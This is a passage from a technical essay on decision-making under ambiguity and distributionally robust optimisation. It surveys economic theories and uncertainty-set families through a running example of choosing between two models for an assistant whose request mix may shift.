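*Aggregate then evaluate* (van Oosten and Wang, 2025) uses the same number in a similar example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, and a decision-maker treats blue as if its probability were 0.25 and yellow as if it were 0.28. These add up to 0.53 rather than the true total of 2/3, and the shortfall is a sign of ambiguity aversion. This approach cleanly separates ambiguity from attitudes to known risks, but the 0.25 still combines the decision-maker's beliefs about blue with a dislike of not knowing how many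 balls are blue.

### Starting from the evidence

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, solve the problem by making the information an explicit part of the theory. Their decision-maker knows that the true distribution lies somewhere in a given set, and ranks pairs, each consisting of an option and the information that comes with it. A bet on black from an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls is one pair, and the same bet on an urn of unknown composition is another.

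Under their axioms, the decision-maker takes the worst case over a selected set of distributions. This set lies inside the evidence set because the axioms require the decision-maker to use exact probabilities when given them, and to prefer one option overall if they would prefer it under every distribution in the evidence set. The selected set may be as small as a single distribution or as large as the evidence set itself.

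This makes it possible to compare two people's caution. Bea is more averse to imprecision than Al if, whenever he prefers a bet with exact odds to the same bet with imprecise odds, she does too. Gajdos and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when Bea's selected set contains Al's for every possible evidence set, even if the two have different attitudes to known risks. The proof needs another axiom, under which people do not care whether a coin toss with known odds follows the uncertain event or forms part of its description. Without it, the theorem compares only the lowest probabilities that Al's and Bea's sets give to each event.

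Additional axioms lead to the shrinking rule in the first row of the table. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the evidence set, $\bar{P}$ its centre and $\lambda$ the fraction of its width that the decision-maker keeps. For an uncertain loss $X$,

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{P}}[X] + \lambda \max_{P' \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbb{E}_{P'}[X],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the selected set. The score is a weighted average of the expected loss at the centre and the worst expected loss that the evidence allows. Ellsberg had already suggested a rule of this form in 1961.

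The fraction $\lambda$ can also be read from prices. The bet on red is worth 1/3 at the centre of the evidence and nothing in the worst case. A gambler who will pay only 1/4 for the bet gives up 1/12 to avoid relying on unknown odds, a quarter of the most anyone could give up. Gajdos and colleagues call this quarter the relative imprecision premium. Under the axioms of the comparison theorem, a person follows the shrinking rule exactly when this premium is the same for every event and every evidence set. An experimenter could test whether it stays the same by changing the contents of the urn.

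Suppose we estimate from the logs that the tenth type's share is between 5% and 25%, and the other nine types split the rest equally. A's expected loss is 2.5 at the centre of this range, 15%, and 3.5 at 25%. A therefore scores $2.5 + \lambda$ and ties with B at $\lambda = 0.5$. Two engineers who agree about the logs can still choose different models, but they can see that they disagree only about $\lambda$.

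The centre of a segment is its midpoint. For other shapes, Gajdos and colleagues use the Steiner point, which is the average, over all directions, of the set's farthest point in each direction. They justify this choice with an axiom that treats no part of the evidence set as more likely because of where it lies. But a designer often does favour one distribution, the nominal one, and Giraud and Tallon describe a version of the rule that starts from such a reference distribution instead. With the nominal share of 10% in place of the centre, A scores $2 + 1.5\lambda$ and the tie moves to $\lambda = 2/3$. An engineer with $\lambda = 0.6$ would ship B when starting from the midpoint and A when starting from the nominal mix.

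Evidence and caution also have different effects when there are more than two options. Gajdos and colleagues consider an investor who divides money between a safe asset, a risky asset with known odds and an asset with imprecise odds. With the parameters they study, less precise information makes the investor hold less of the imprecise asset and more of the risky one, while greater aversion to imprecision reduces both holdings. An analyst who treated thin evidence as extra caution would wrongly predict that the investor holds less of the risky asset.

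### Inferring beliefs from choices

Outsiders often don't know what information a decision-maker had. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, try to separate perception from attitude using choices alone. They begin with an experiment by Fox and Tversky, in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced bets on the temperature in San Francisco and Istanbul. On average, the pedestrians offered about $41 for a pair of complementary bets on San Francisco and about $25 for the same pair on Istanbul. Since one bet in each pair was sure to win, a belief that Istanbul is hot or cold can't explain the gap.

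Their method looks for preferences that survive hedging. One option is unambiguously better than another if it stays better when the person mixes both with any third option, in any proportion. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that there is a set $C$ of distributions such that one option is unambiguously better exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every member of $C$. They interpret $C$ as the ambiguity the person perceives. The value of any option $f$ is then

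$$V(f) = a(f) \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + (1 - a(f)) \max_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $a(f)$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures ambiguity aversion. Maxmin expected utility is the case in which $a$ is always 1, the most averse attitude possible for a given $C$.

Applied to the urn, the method gives all three gamblers the same description: a range of 1/4 to 5/12 and maximal aversion. That is true of the second gambler, but the other two have a range of 0 to 2/3 in mind and are only moderately cautious. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it will appear to perceive none, because the method detects only what affects behaviour. It also treats any sensitivity to hedging as a response to ambiguity, although people show similar patterns when they know the odds. The set $C$ is a good summary of how someone chooses, but the logs are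 still needed.

The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separates the two with a second layer of probability. The decision-maker has a set of candidate distributions $\pi$ and a belief $\mu$ about which one is correct. The value of an option is

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(f)]\big)\Big].$$

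The belief $\mu$ describes the ambiguity, and the curve $\varphi$ describes the attitude to it. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, only the average over the candidates matters, but if it bends downwards, bad candidates count for more.

Suppose two forecasts put the tenth type's share at 10% and 30%, and an engineer thinks them equally likely to be right. A's expected loss is 2 under the first and 4 under the second. These average to 3, which is B's expected loss under both. A more cautious engineer squares the expected loss under each forecast before averaging. A then scores $(4 + 16)/2 = 10$ and B scores 9, so this engineer prefers B. If market research lowers the probability of the 30% forecast to a quarter, A's score falls to 7 and the engineer prefers A. The research changed the engineer's belief but not the squaring, which expresses caution.

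The smooth model also gives slight doubts less weight than the worst-case model does. Suppose the tenth type's share is 10%, give or take one percentage point. The worst-case loss of A rises from 2 to 2.1. An engineer who gives shares of 9% and 11% equal probability and takes the root mean square of the expected losses gets only 2.0025. With a margin of ten percentage points, the figures are 3 and about 2.24. Ilut and Schneider describe this difference as general: the penalty for ambiguity grows in proportion to the doubt in the worst-case model, but much more slowly at first in the smooth one. A designer who picks a hard set therefore gives even small doubts noticeable weight.

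Researchers dispute whether the smooth model separates evidence from caution. Gajdos and colleagues object that $\mu$ is subjective, so the separation holds only if the beliefs that choices reveal match the information the person has. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the model on different grounds in 2010, using new thought experiments in the style of Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them naturally. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a firmer foundation in one special case, where the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution. A stable mix of requests fits that case, since long enough logs would reveal it. For a product entering a new market, though, an engineer may have no more basis for the probabilities in $\mu$ than for the mix itself.

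### Penalties in place of a boundary

A hard set treats a share of 25% as fully possible and a share of 25.1% as impossible. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the boundary with a penalty $c(Q)$ for each distribution. For losses, their rule becomes

$$\rho(X) = \max_{Q}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - c(Q)\big\}.$$

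A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives back the ordinary worst case. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier proposed a penalty proportional to relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q \| P)$ from the nominal distribution. With a weight of $1/\gamma$, it leads to the entropic risk measure:

$$\max_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\gamma} D(Q \| P)\Big\} = \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma X}\big].$$

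To see why, let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies the nominal probability of each case by $e^{\gamma X}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. By the definition of the divergence, the expression in braces equals the right-hand side minus $D(Q \| Q^*)/\gamma$ for every $Q$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the maximum occurs at $Q = Q^*$.

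Models A and B tie at $\gamma \approx 0.15$. At that value, the worst-case distribution $Q^*$ raises the tenth type's share from 10% to about 33%, where A's expected loss is 4.35, and the penalty subtracts 1.35. A hard limit on the share subtracts nothing, so it produces a tie at only 20%. The engineer therefore does not find the worst distribution in a penalised problem fully credible, and a colleague would be mistaken to read 33% as the largest share the evidence supports.

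The same formula also describes an expected-utility maximiser who trusts $P$ completely and has the utility function $-e^{\gamma X}$, which economists call exponential utility. Such a person ranks models by $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma X}]$, and this gives the same order as ranking them by $\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma X}]$. An engineer who ships B at $\gamma = 0.2$ may therefore distrust the nominal mix or may simply dislike large losses.

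We can distinguish these two engineers by how they rate gambles with agreed odds. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between a loss of 0 and a loss of 10. An engineer who doubts only the request mix, and is neutral toward known risks, finds the toss as bad as a certain loss of 5, while one with exponential utility and $\gamma = 0.15$ finds it as bad as a certain loss of about 6.7. Strzalecki, who axiomatized Hansen and Sargent's rule, shows more generally how to measure its parameters from observable choices.

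Maccheroni and colleagues put the attitude to risk in the utility function and the attitude to ambiguity in the penalty. But a reader can't tell from the penalty alone whether it reflects evidence or caution, and a hard set has the same problem. A high penalty on a 33% share may mean that such a share is implausible given the logs, or that the engineer isn't very worried about it. An engineer who wants to keep these reasons apart has to write them down.

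### Letting the stakes decide

A designer may be fairly sure that a share lies in a narrow range and very sure that it lies in a wider one. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposes that a probability judgement should affect a decision only if the decision-maker holds it with enough confidence, and that higher stakes require more confidence. A designer who follows this proposal would keep several nested sets and use a larger one when more is at stake.

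Climate scientists already report some findings in a suitable form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives the example of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3°C. Scientists have high confidence that the value is likely between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. The words "likely" and "very likely" describe the climate, and the confidence levels describe how well the evidence supports each statement.

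An engineer could report the tenth type's share in the same way.

| Confidence that the range contains the true share | Range | Worst-case loss of A | Worst-case loss of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% to 12% | 2.2 | 3 | A |
| Medium | 5% to 18% | 2.8 | 3 | A |
| High | 2% to 30% | 4 | 3 | B |

With the same table of evidence, a team that drafts party invitations might accept medium confidence and ship A, while a team that answers questions about medicine doses might demand high confidence and ship B. Under Hill's rule, the stakes change the set, so a ranking can reverse when every loss grows a thousandfold. No coherent risk measure permits such a reversal.

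Hill separates the ranking of judgements by confidence from a "cautiousness coefficient", which sets how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Someone still has to choose that coefficient and decide how to measure the stakes. In the example, the answer depends entirely on whether a given use calls for medium or high confidence, and a team that wanted to ship A could argue for medium. That argument would at least be about the stakes, which users and managers can discuss, rather than hidden in the choice of a radius.

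The approach also affects how experts should write reports. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) links confidence to Keynes's weight of evidence, which is roughly how much evidence lies behind a probability, as opposed to how high the probability is. An expert who reports only one range has to guess how cautious readers want to be, whereas reporting several ranges with their confidence levels lets readers choose for themselves.

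### When every forecast may be wrong

An evidence set usually comes from a list of models, all of which may be wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) treats this possibility separately from doubt about which model on the list is best. It calls the listed models structured, because each has some scientific or practical motivation. All other distributions are unstructured, and are used only to test how badly a decision could turn out if the structured models are wrong.

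Their rule penalises each distribution by its distance from the nearest structured model. With a relative-entropy penalty and a list $\mathcal{M}$ of structured models, the score of a loss is

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{M}}\; \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\gamma X}\big].$$

The maximum over $\mathcal{M}$ guards against picking the wrong model from the list, and $\gamma$ guards against errors that all the models share. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the ordinary worst case over the list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call someone who uses this worst-case rule misspecification neutral, meaning that they know the models may all be wrong but aren't worried about it.

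Suppose three forecasts put the tenth type's share at 5%, 10% and 15%.

| Forecast share of the tenth type | Expected loss of A | Score of A with $\gamma = 0.1$ | Loss and score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.82 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 2.59 | 3 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 3.29 | 3 |

All three forecasts favour A, so an engineer who plans for the worst of them ships A. An engineer with $\gamma = 0.1$ ships B, because a moderate error in the 15% forecast would have serious consequences. The choice switches from A to B at $\gamma \approx 0.067$. If the write-up didn't separate evidence from caution, a manager might conclude that the second engineer had seen a more alarming forecast.

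The rule combines two kinds of preference. The first ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for the penalty. In the table, this leaves A and B unranked, since A has the lower score for two forecasts and the higher score for one. The second kind of preference always gives a decision, and in such cases the cautious choice is the option with a certain result. A team could report both that the evidence does not settle the choice at this level of distrust and that B is the cautious choice.

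Like a CVaR set, a relative-entropy penalty gives no weight to a case that has zero probability under every structured model. If all three forecasts leave out an eleventh type of request, no value of $\gamma$ will make the engineer prepare for it. The general theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues allows distances without this property, but the designer must still describe the missing case before any distance can apply to it.

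### Writing the two down separately

This suggests first writing down the set that the evidence supports, without adjusting it for comfort, and then recording how much of that set the training or the test will use, and why. For the assistant, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence set | The tenth type makes up 5% to 25% of requests, based on logs from four markets |
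| Starting point | The nominal share, 10% |
| Fraction of the evidence used | 0.8 |
| Reason for the fraction | Failures on the tenth type are hard to reverse |
| Resulting uncertainty set | 6% to 22% |
| Decision | Ship B, since A's worst-case loss is 3.2 |

The first entry should depend only on data and arguments about data, and statistical rules can sometimes supply it. If logs from one market look unreliable, the engineer should widen the evidence set and say so, instead of quietly raising the fraction. Giraud and Tallon point out that people may have good grounds to distrust information that others call objective, and that such distrust can explain a gap between the stated evidence and someone's behaviour. Recording the distrust in the evidence set lets colleagues check whether it is justified.

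When new information arrives, the team replaces the first entry and recalculates. Giraud and Tallon note that this works even for news that ordinary probability updating can't easily handle, such as two experts agreeing to submit a single joint estimate. If new logs narrow the range to between 9% and 21%, the uncertainty set becomes 9.2% to 18.8%, A's worst-case loss falls to 2.88, and the team ships A. The team doesn't have to reconsider how cautious to be, because the failures are as hard to reverse as before.

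If the team becomes less cautious and lowers the fraction from 0.8 to 0.6 while the logs stay the same, A's worst-case loss drops from 3.2 to 2.9 and the decision also switches to A. The record then shows that the team accepted more exposure to the tenth type without learning anything new about the requests, and the team has to explain why in the entry for the reason.

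## Choosing the kind of shift and how large it may be

In the record for the assistant, the uncertainty set was a single range, 6% to 22% for the share of the tenth type of request. A range is enough when the engineer knows which share is likely to change. If any of the shares might change, the engineer needs a measure of the distance between mixes, and the uncertainty set contains every mix within a chosen distance of the nominal one. The measure determines which family the set belongs to, and two measures can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

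Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest looking first at the losses of the solution from ordinary optimisation. If the designer is worried about a few very large losses, they should pick a family whose worst cases make those losses more common. Before choosing a size, it also helps to check that the family can change the ranking of the candidate models, because some widely used sets cannot.

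### What a small set penalises

For small sets, Gotoh, Kim and Lim show that

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_r} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[X] + g(r)\, S(X).$$

Here $r$ is the size of the set and $g(r)$ is a growth factor, usually $r$ or $\sqrt{r}$. The last term, $S(X)$, is the worst-case sensitivity, the initial rate at which the worst-case expected loss rises as the set grows from size zero. A designer who trains against a small set is therefore minimising the mean loss plus a penalty, and the choice of family determines what that penalty measures.

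The chi-square distance shows where the formula comes from. Let case $i$ have nominal probability $p_i$ and loss $X_i$, let $m$ be the mean loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and write another distribution as $q_i = p_i(1 + t_i)$. The changes must cancel out, so $\sum_i p_i t_i = 0$. The chi-square distance from the nominal distribution is $\sum_i p_i t_i^2$, and the set allows it to be at most $r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss can rise by no more than

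$$\sum_i p_i t_i (X_i - m) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i p_i t_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i (X_i - m)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{r}\,\sigma.$$

The rise reaches this limit when each $t_i$ is proportional to $X_i - m$, so the worst mix makes each case more common in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the mean. The worst-case loss is then exactly $m + \sigma\sqrt{r}$, unless $r$ is so large that some probability would have to be negative. For Model A, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, this is $2 + 3\sqrt{r}$. Model A ties with B at $r = 1/9$, where the tenth type's share has doubled to 20%.

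Other smooth divergences, including Kullback–Leibler, are close to a multiple of the chi-square distance near the nominal distribution, so they also penalise the standard deviation. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so even a tiny radius matters. A radius of 0.01 raises A's score from 2 to 2.3, and a radius four times as large only doubles that increase.

Total variation measures the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a share $\varepsilon$ can move, the expected loss rises most when it moves from the cases with the lowest loss to the case with the highest. For A, each unit moved adds $11 - 1 = 10$, so the worst-case loss is $2 + 10\varepsilon$, which equals B's at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

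Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, explain total variation as a combination of two kinds of damage. An adversary can add bad cases by replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all requests with the worst type, which worsens A's result by $9\varepsilon$. The adversary can also delete good cases and scale up the rest, as in a CVaR set, which worsens A's result by about $\varepsilon$. Together, the two worsen it by $10\varepsilon$.

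The next table adds model C from earlier, which loses 1 on five types and 4 on the other five. B scores 3 throughout.

| Family | What a small set penalises | A's worst case | C's worst case | Sizes at which C is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius $r$ | Standard deviation | $2 + 3\sqrt{r}$ | $2.5 + 1.5\sqrt{r}$ | None |
| Total variation, share $\varepsilon$ | Largest loss minus smallest | $2 + 10\varepsilon$ | $2.5 + 3\varepsilon$ | 0.07 to 0.17 |
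| Weight $\varepsilon$ on the worst tenth of cases, the rest on the mean | CVaR minus mean | $2 + 9\varepsilon$ | $2.5 + 1.5\varepsilon$ | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| No type above $1 + \varepsilon$ times its nominal share | Mean minus smallest loss | $2 + \varepsilon$ | $2.5 + 1.5\varepsilon$ | None |

As the radius grows, an engineer using the chi-square set switches directly from A to B and never chooses C. With the total variation set, C is the right choice over a range of moderate radii.

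The last row is the CVaR set with $\alpha = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$. When the cap is only slightly above the nominal shares, the adversary can do little except remove some of the best cases and spread their probability over all the others. The penalty then depends on how good the good cases are, and C looks more fragile than A. This does not suit the many people who choose CVaR because they fear the bad tail. Giving a fixed tail average a small weight, as in the row above, penalises the bad tail at every size.

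The small-set formula can be inaccurate for larger sets. Gotoh, Kim and Lim note in *Worst-Case Sensitivity* (2020) that the formula gives an upper bound when the size enters without a square root. With a cap of three times the nominal share, it gives C a score of 5.5, though C never loses more than 4. For the Kullback–Leibler set, the formula can also give too low a score, which is why it put the switch from A to B at too large a radius.

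Transport distances such as Wasserstein measure both how much probability moves and how far. The penalty is the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance, so someone has to set the distances between request types. If the tenth type is one unit from every other type, A's worst case is again $2 + 10\varepsilon$. If it is five units away, because the people who send such requests have little in common with ordinary users, the worst case is $2 + 2\varepsilon$ and A keeps its lead until $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

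Unlike chi-square and CVaR sets, a transport set can also move probability to cases that the data do not contain. Suppose the engineer adds an eleventh type of request that nobody has ever sent, with a loss of 20 and a distance of four units from all the others. The steepest rise in loss per unit of distance is then $19/4$, and A's worst case becomes $2 + 4.75\varepsilon$. The engineer has to supply both the loss and the distance, because neither comes from the logs.

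### Families that give opposite advice

Gotoh, Kim and Lim test several families on a stock-ordering problem in their 2025 paper. A shop pays 2 for each item and sells it for 10, leftover items are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs another 4. They simulate 100 demand figures, most from a population with a mean of 10 and the rest from one with a mean of 100. Ordering 24 items gives the highest average profit.

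A chi-square set with a large radius raises the order to 44, because the shop's worst outcomes come when demand far exceeds stock, and a bigger order makes them less severe. A capped set lowers the order to 18, which reduces the best outcomes and lengthens the bad tail. Both orders are "robust" in the sense that each minimises a worst-case loss, but the order of 18 is more fragile than the ordinary solution when measured by standard deviation.

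A transport set does not change the best order here until it becomes very large. For any order within the range of recorded demand, the most damaging small change is to lose a sale worth 10. Every such order gets the same penalty, so the best order is still 24, which the simpler ordinary calculation also gives.

Sizes do not carry over between families of uncertainty sets either. For a portfolio of 30 industry indexes, Gotoh and colleagues got the same average loss in the worst tenth of months (5.91) with a total-variation set of size 0.004 and a capped set of size 0.15. Definitions of the same distance also differ in scale, some by a factor of one half, so a radius means little without the definition used.

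### When no size changes the ranking

Many tests score each answer as right or wrong, so the loss is 0 or 1. With this loss, an uncertainty set based on a divergence such as chi-square or Kullback–Leibler cannot reverse two classifiers' ranking by average loss, however large the set is. Weihua Hu and colleagues proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018).

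Let $e$ be a classifier's error rate under the nominal distribution. A divergence measures only how much the probability of each case changes, so the smallest shift that raises the error rate to $s$ scales up the probability of every error by one factor and scales down the probability of every correct answer by another. The size of this shift depends only on $e$ and $s$, and it shrinks as $e$ gets closer to $s$. A classifier with a higher nominal error rate can therefore never have a lower worst-case error rate.

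For the chi-square set, the worst-case error rate is $e + \sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$, up to a maximum of 1. With $r = 1/9$, error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become about 12%, 20% and 33%. The rates are higher but their order is the same, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate still has the lowest worst-case error rate.

The same thing happens to the assistant if the engineer counts any loss above 2 as a failure. A fails on a tenth of requests and B fails on all of them, so B is not the better choice at any radius. The earlier reversals depended on the sizes of the losses, which the engineer discards by recording only whether each loss is above 2.

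Hu and colleagues address this by assuming more about the shift. The designer divides the cases into groups and assumes that the groups' shares may change while the cases inside each group stay the same. Suppose rare images make up 10% of the total. Classifier X makes errors on 2% of common images and 40% of rare ones, while classifier Y makes errors on 6% of both. Their ordinary error rates are 5.8% and 6%, so X does better under every divergence set on single images. If rare images can rise to 30% of the total, X's error rate can reach 13.4%, while Y's stays at 6%.

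The assumption helps because it weakens the adversary. An adversary who reweights single images can pick out Y's mistakes wherever they are, but one who reweights whole groups has to take 94 correct answers along with every six errors. This only works if the groups are the right ones. If Y's mistakes all fell on images from one camera, and nobody had made that camera a group, the adversary could not single them out. Transport sets are another way to limit the adversary, since they account for how far a correct answer lies from the nearest mistake.

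### What a larger set costs

Once the designer has chosen a family of shifts, the size of the allowed shift determines how much ordinary performance they give up. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called this the price of robustness in a 2004 paper of the same name on planning with uncertain quantities. Moving from A to B raises the mean loss from 2 to 3, so the price is 1.

Bertsimas and Sim limit how many quantities may take their worst values at the same time. Suppose a driver has 100 stops, each of which may take up to a minute more or less than planned. Guarding against every delay at once means keeping 100 minutes in reserve. If the planner assumes that at most $\Gamma$ stops reach their full delay, a reserve of $\Gamma$ minutes is enough. When the delays are independent and as likely to be early as late, the chance of exceeding the reserve with $n$ stops is at most

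$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

With $\Gamma = 25$ this is about 4.4%, so the planner keeps a quarter of the full reserve and is still covered more than 95% of the time. But that coverage depends on the delays being independent. Snow delays every stop together, and then 25 minutes may be far too little. A low price of robustness sometimes reflects an assumption about the kind of shift rather than good planning.

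### Coverage and cross-validation

A common rule makes the uncertainty set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. This ties the set's size to the amount of data, but Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) object in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that the 95% level has nothing to do with the decision or its consequences.

For a log of $n$ requests of ten types, $n$ times the chi-square distance between the logged mix and the true one approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The 95% point of that distribution is 16.9, so the rule sets $r = 16.9/n$. When the log has more than 152 requests, $r$ falls below $1/9$ and the engineer switches from B to A.

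Suppose a colleague splits each type into ten subtypes with the same losses. There are now 100 labels, the 95% point rises to 123.2, and the engineer needs 1,109 logged requests before A wins. The finer labels have made the team more cautious, even though the models, users and stakes are unchanged and nobody chose to be more cautious.

In the terms of Gajdos and colleagues' rule, coverage always keeps the full width of the evidence, a fraction of 1, whether the assistant drafts invitations or answers medical questions. It also accounts only for sampling error. With a million logged requests, the radius is close to zero, even if the company is about to launch in a country where the tenth type is very common.

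Cross-validation errs in the other direction. The designer trains with several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on data held back from training. Those data have the nominal mix, so A's loss is about 2 and B's is about 3, and the designer picks A. Judging only by average performance on more of the same data reflects the attitude of someone who is neutral toward risk and expects no shift. Robust training can improve that average, but Gotoh and colleagues prove that an improvement isn't guaranteed and that any gain will be small. In their test on breast-cancer diagnoses, the best setting improved the average by 1.1%.

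### Reading the trade-off from a frontier

Their own proposal is to show the designer what each size buys. The steps are as follows.

1. Draw a new data set of the same length from the original one, at random and with repetition.
2. Find the robust solution for this data set at each of several sizes.
3. Record the mean and variance of each solution's results on the original data.
4. Repeat many times, combine the results for each size (counting the variation between repetitions as part of the variance) and plot mean against variance.

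In one example, an investor chooses among ten industry portfolios using only 50 months of returns. The weight $\delta$ in a penalised rule sets the amount of robustness. It has the same role as $\gamma$ in the entropic measure, and $\delta = 0$ is ordinary optimisation. Raising $\delta$ from 0 to 3 reduces the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its expected value by 0.07%.

| Rule for the size | Chosen $\delta$ in the portfolio example |
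|---|---|
| Best average result on resampled data | 0 |
| Reading the frontier | Between 2 and 5 |
| 95% coverage | 58 |

Tuning for the average would have meant rejecting protection that barely reduced it, while requiring 95% coverage would have selected portfolios at the most conservative end of the range. Over three later 50-month periods, those portfolios had low variance but gave up a substantial amount of expected utility.

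The average is nearly flat around the ordinary solution, which maximizes it, so a small step toward robustness barely lowers the average, while the variance starts falling at once. With plenty of data, the loss in the average grows in proportion to $\delta^2$ and the reduction in variance in proportion to $\delta$. Halving a small $\delta$ therefore halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss in the average to a quarter.

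This result requires a decision that can change gradually and a reward that is concave in it. With only A and B to choose from, the reward has no curved peak. If an engineer sends a randomly chosen share $w$ of traffic to B, the mean loss is $2 + w$ and the standard deviation across request types is $3(1 - w)$. The first tenth of traffic moved to B therefore adds as much to the mean loss as the last.

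The stock-ordering problem from the 2025 paper is also a warning, because cutting sensitivity by about a tenth, from 211 to 190, lowers expected profit by more than a fifth, from 13.2 to 10.3. Gotoh and colleagues respond by changing the problem. If the shop pays a fee for the right to return unsold items at 0.75 each, sensitivity at an order of 44 falls from 186 to 178 with no change in expected profit. This assumes the supplier charges only what the right is worth on average, and a real supplier would want more. When every radius on the frontier gives up too much expected profit, redesigning the product may help more than looking for a better radius.

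A frontier makes the tradeoff more visible than the other rules do, but the designer still has to choose a point on it by deciding how much average performance a given cut in variance is worth.

### Starting from a target loss

A manager may know what loss the company can tolerate without knowing what a radius of 0.1 means. In robust satisficing, the manager sets that loss as the target, and the designer looks for the model that meets it over the largest possible uncertainty set. The coverage approach instead fixes the size of the set and then finds the worst-case loss.

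With total variation as the family, the three models compare like this.

| Target loss | Shift A can withstand | Shift C can withstand | Shift B can withstand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Misses the target | A |
| 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Misses the target | C |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | Any | B |

A more demanding target leads to a less robust model. A target of 2.6 rules out the safe model, because its loss on an ordinary day is higher than that, and leaves the company with A, whose loss can reach 11. A manager who sets an ambitious target to show high standards may not realise that it commits the company to the fragile model.

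The rule also doesn't account for how far the loss rises above the target. Suppose two models both meet a target loss of 3 up to a shift of 0.1. They rank equally under satisficing, even if at a shift of 0.2 one has a loss of 4 and the other a loss of 40. One advantage of a target over a radius is that people outside the engineering team can argue about what it should be.

### Asking the decision-maker

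Another possibility is to ask the decision-maker questions that show how cautious they are. Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, use answers to questions about pairs of gambles. They take one example from a survey that asks investors to imagine choosing between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000.

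Their other example is an investment in a country with a 50% chance of recession. One option loses 10% in a recession and gains 30% otherwise. Another has the same two outcomes with the same odds, but which one occurs doesn't depend on whether there is a recession. Someone who prefers the second option cares about when the loss comes as well as how likely it is, and no risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes, such as CVaR, can describe that preference.

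A person's answers to a few questions never identify their risk measure completely, so Delage and Li keep every measure that fits the answers and the axioms the person accepts. They then rank the options by the most pessimistic of these measures. This applies worst-case reasoning to uncertainty about the person's own attitude to risk.

Suppose we know that an engineer's risk attitude is a CVaR, but we don't know its $\alpha$. We ask the engineer about a gamble that loses 10 with a known probability of 20% and otherwise loses nothing. Its CVaR is $2/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.2. The engineer says the gamble is worse than a certain loss of 3 but no worse than a certain loss of 5, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.67. A's score, $1 + 1/\alpha$, therefore lies between 2.5 and 3.5. On the pessimistic reading, A scores 3.5 and we choose B.

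If the engineer adds that the gamble is no worse than a certain loss of 3.8, then $\alpha$ is at least 0.53, A scores at most 2.9, and the method chooses A. The choice changes even though the engineer is no bolder than before, because the method had assumed caution where it lacked information about the engineer's preferences. Delage and Li point out that with no questions and only the basic axioms, the method would rate every option by its worst single case.

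Answers about gambles with known odds also don't measure how someone feels about unknown odds. A team that uses them to set a radius assumes the two attitudes are the same, but the choices in Ellsberg's experiment suggest that they differ for many people. The team could instead ask about the request mix directly, for instance how large a guaranteed loss the engineer would accept to avoid depending on next year's mix. But the answer would combine the engineer's caution with their beliefs about the mix, which the separate record was meant to keep apart.

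### Learning the set from data

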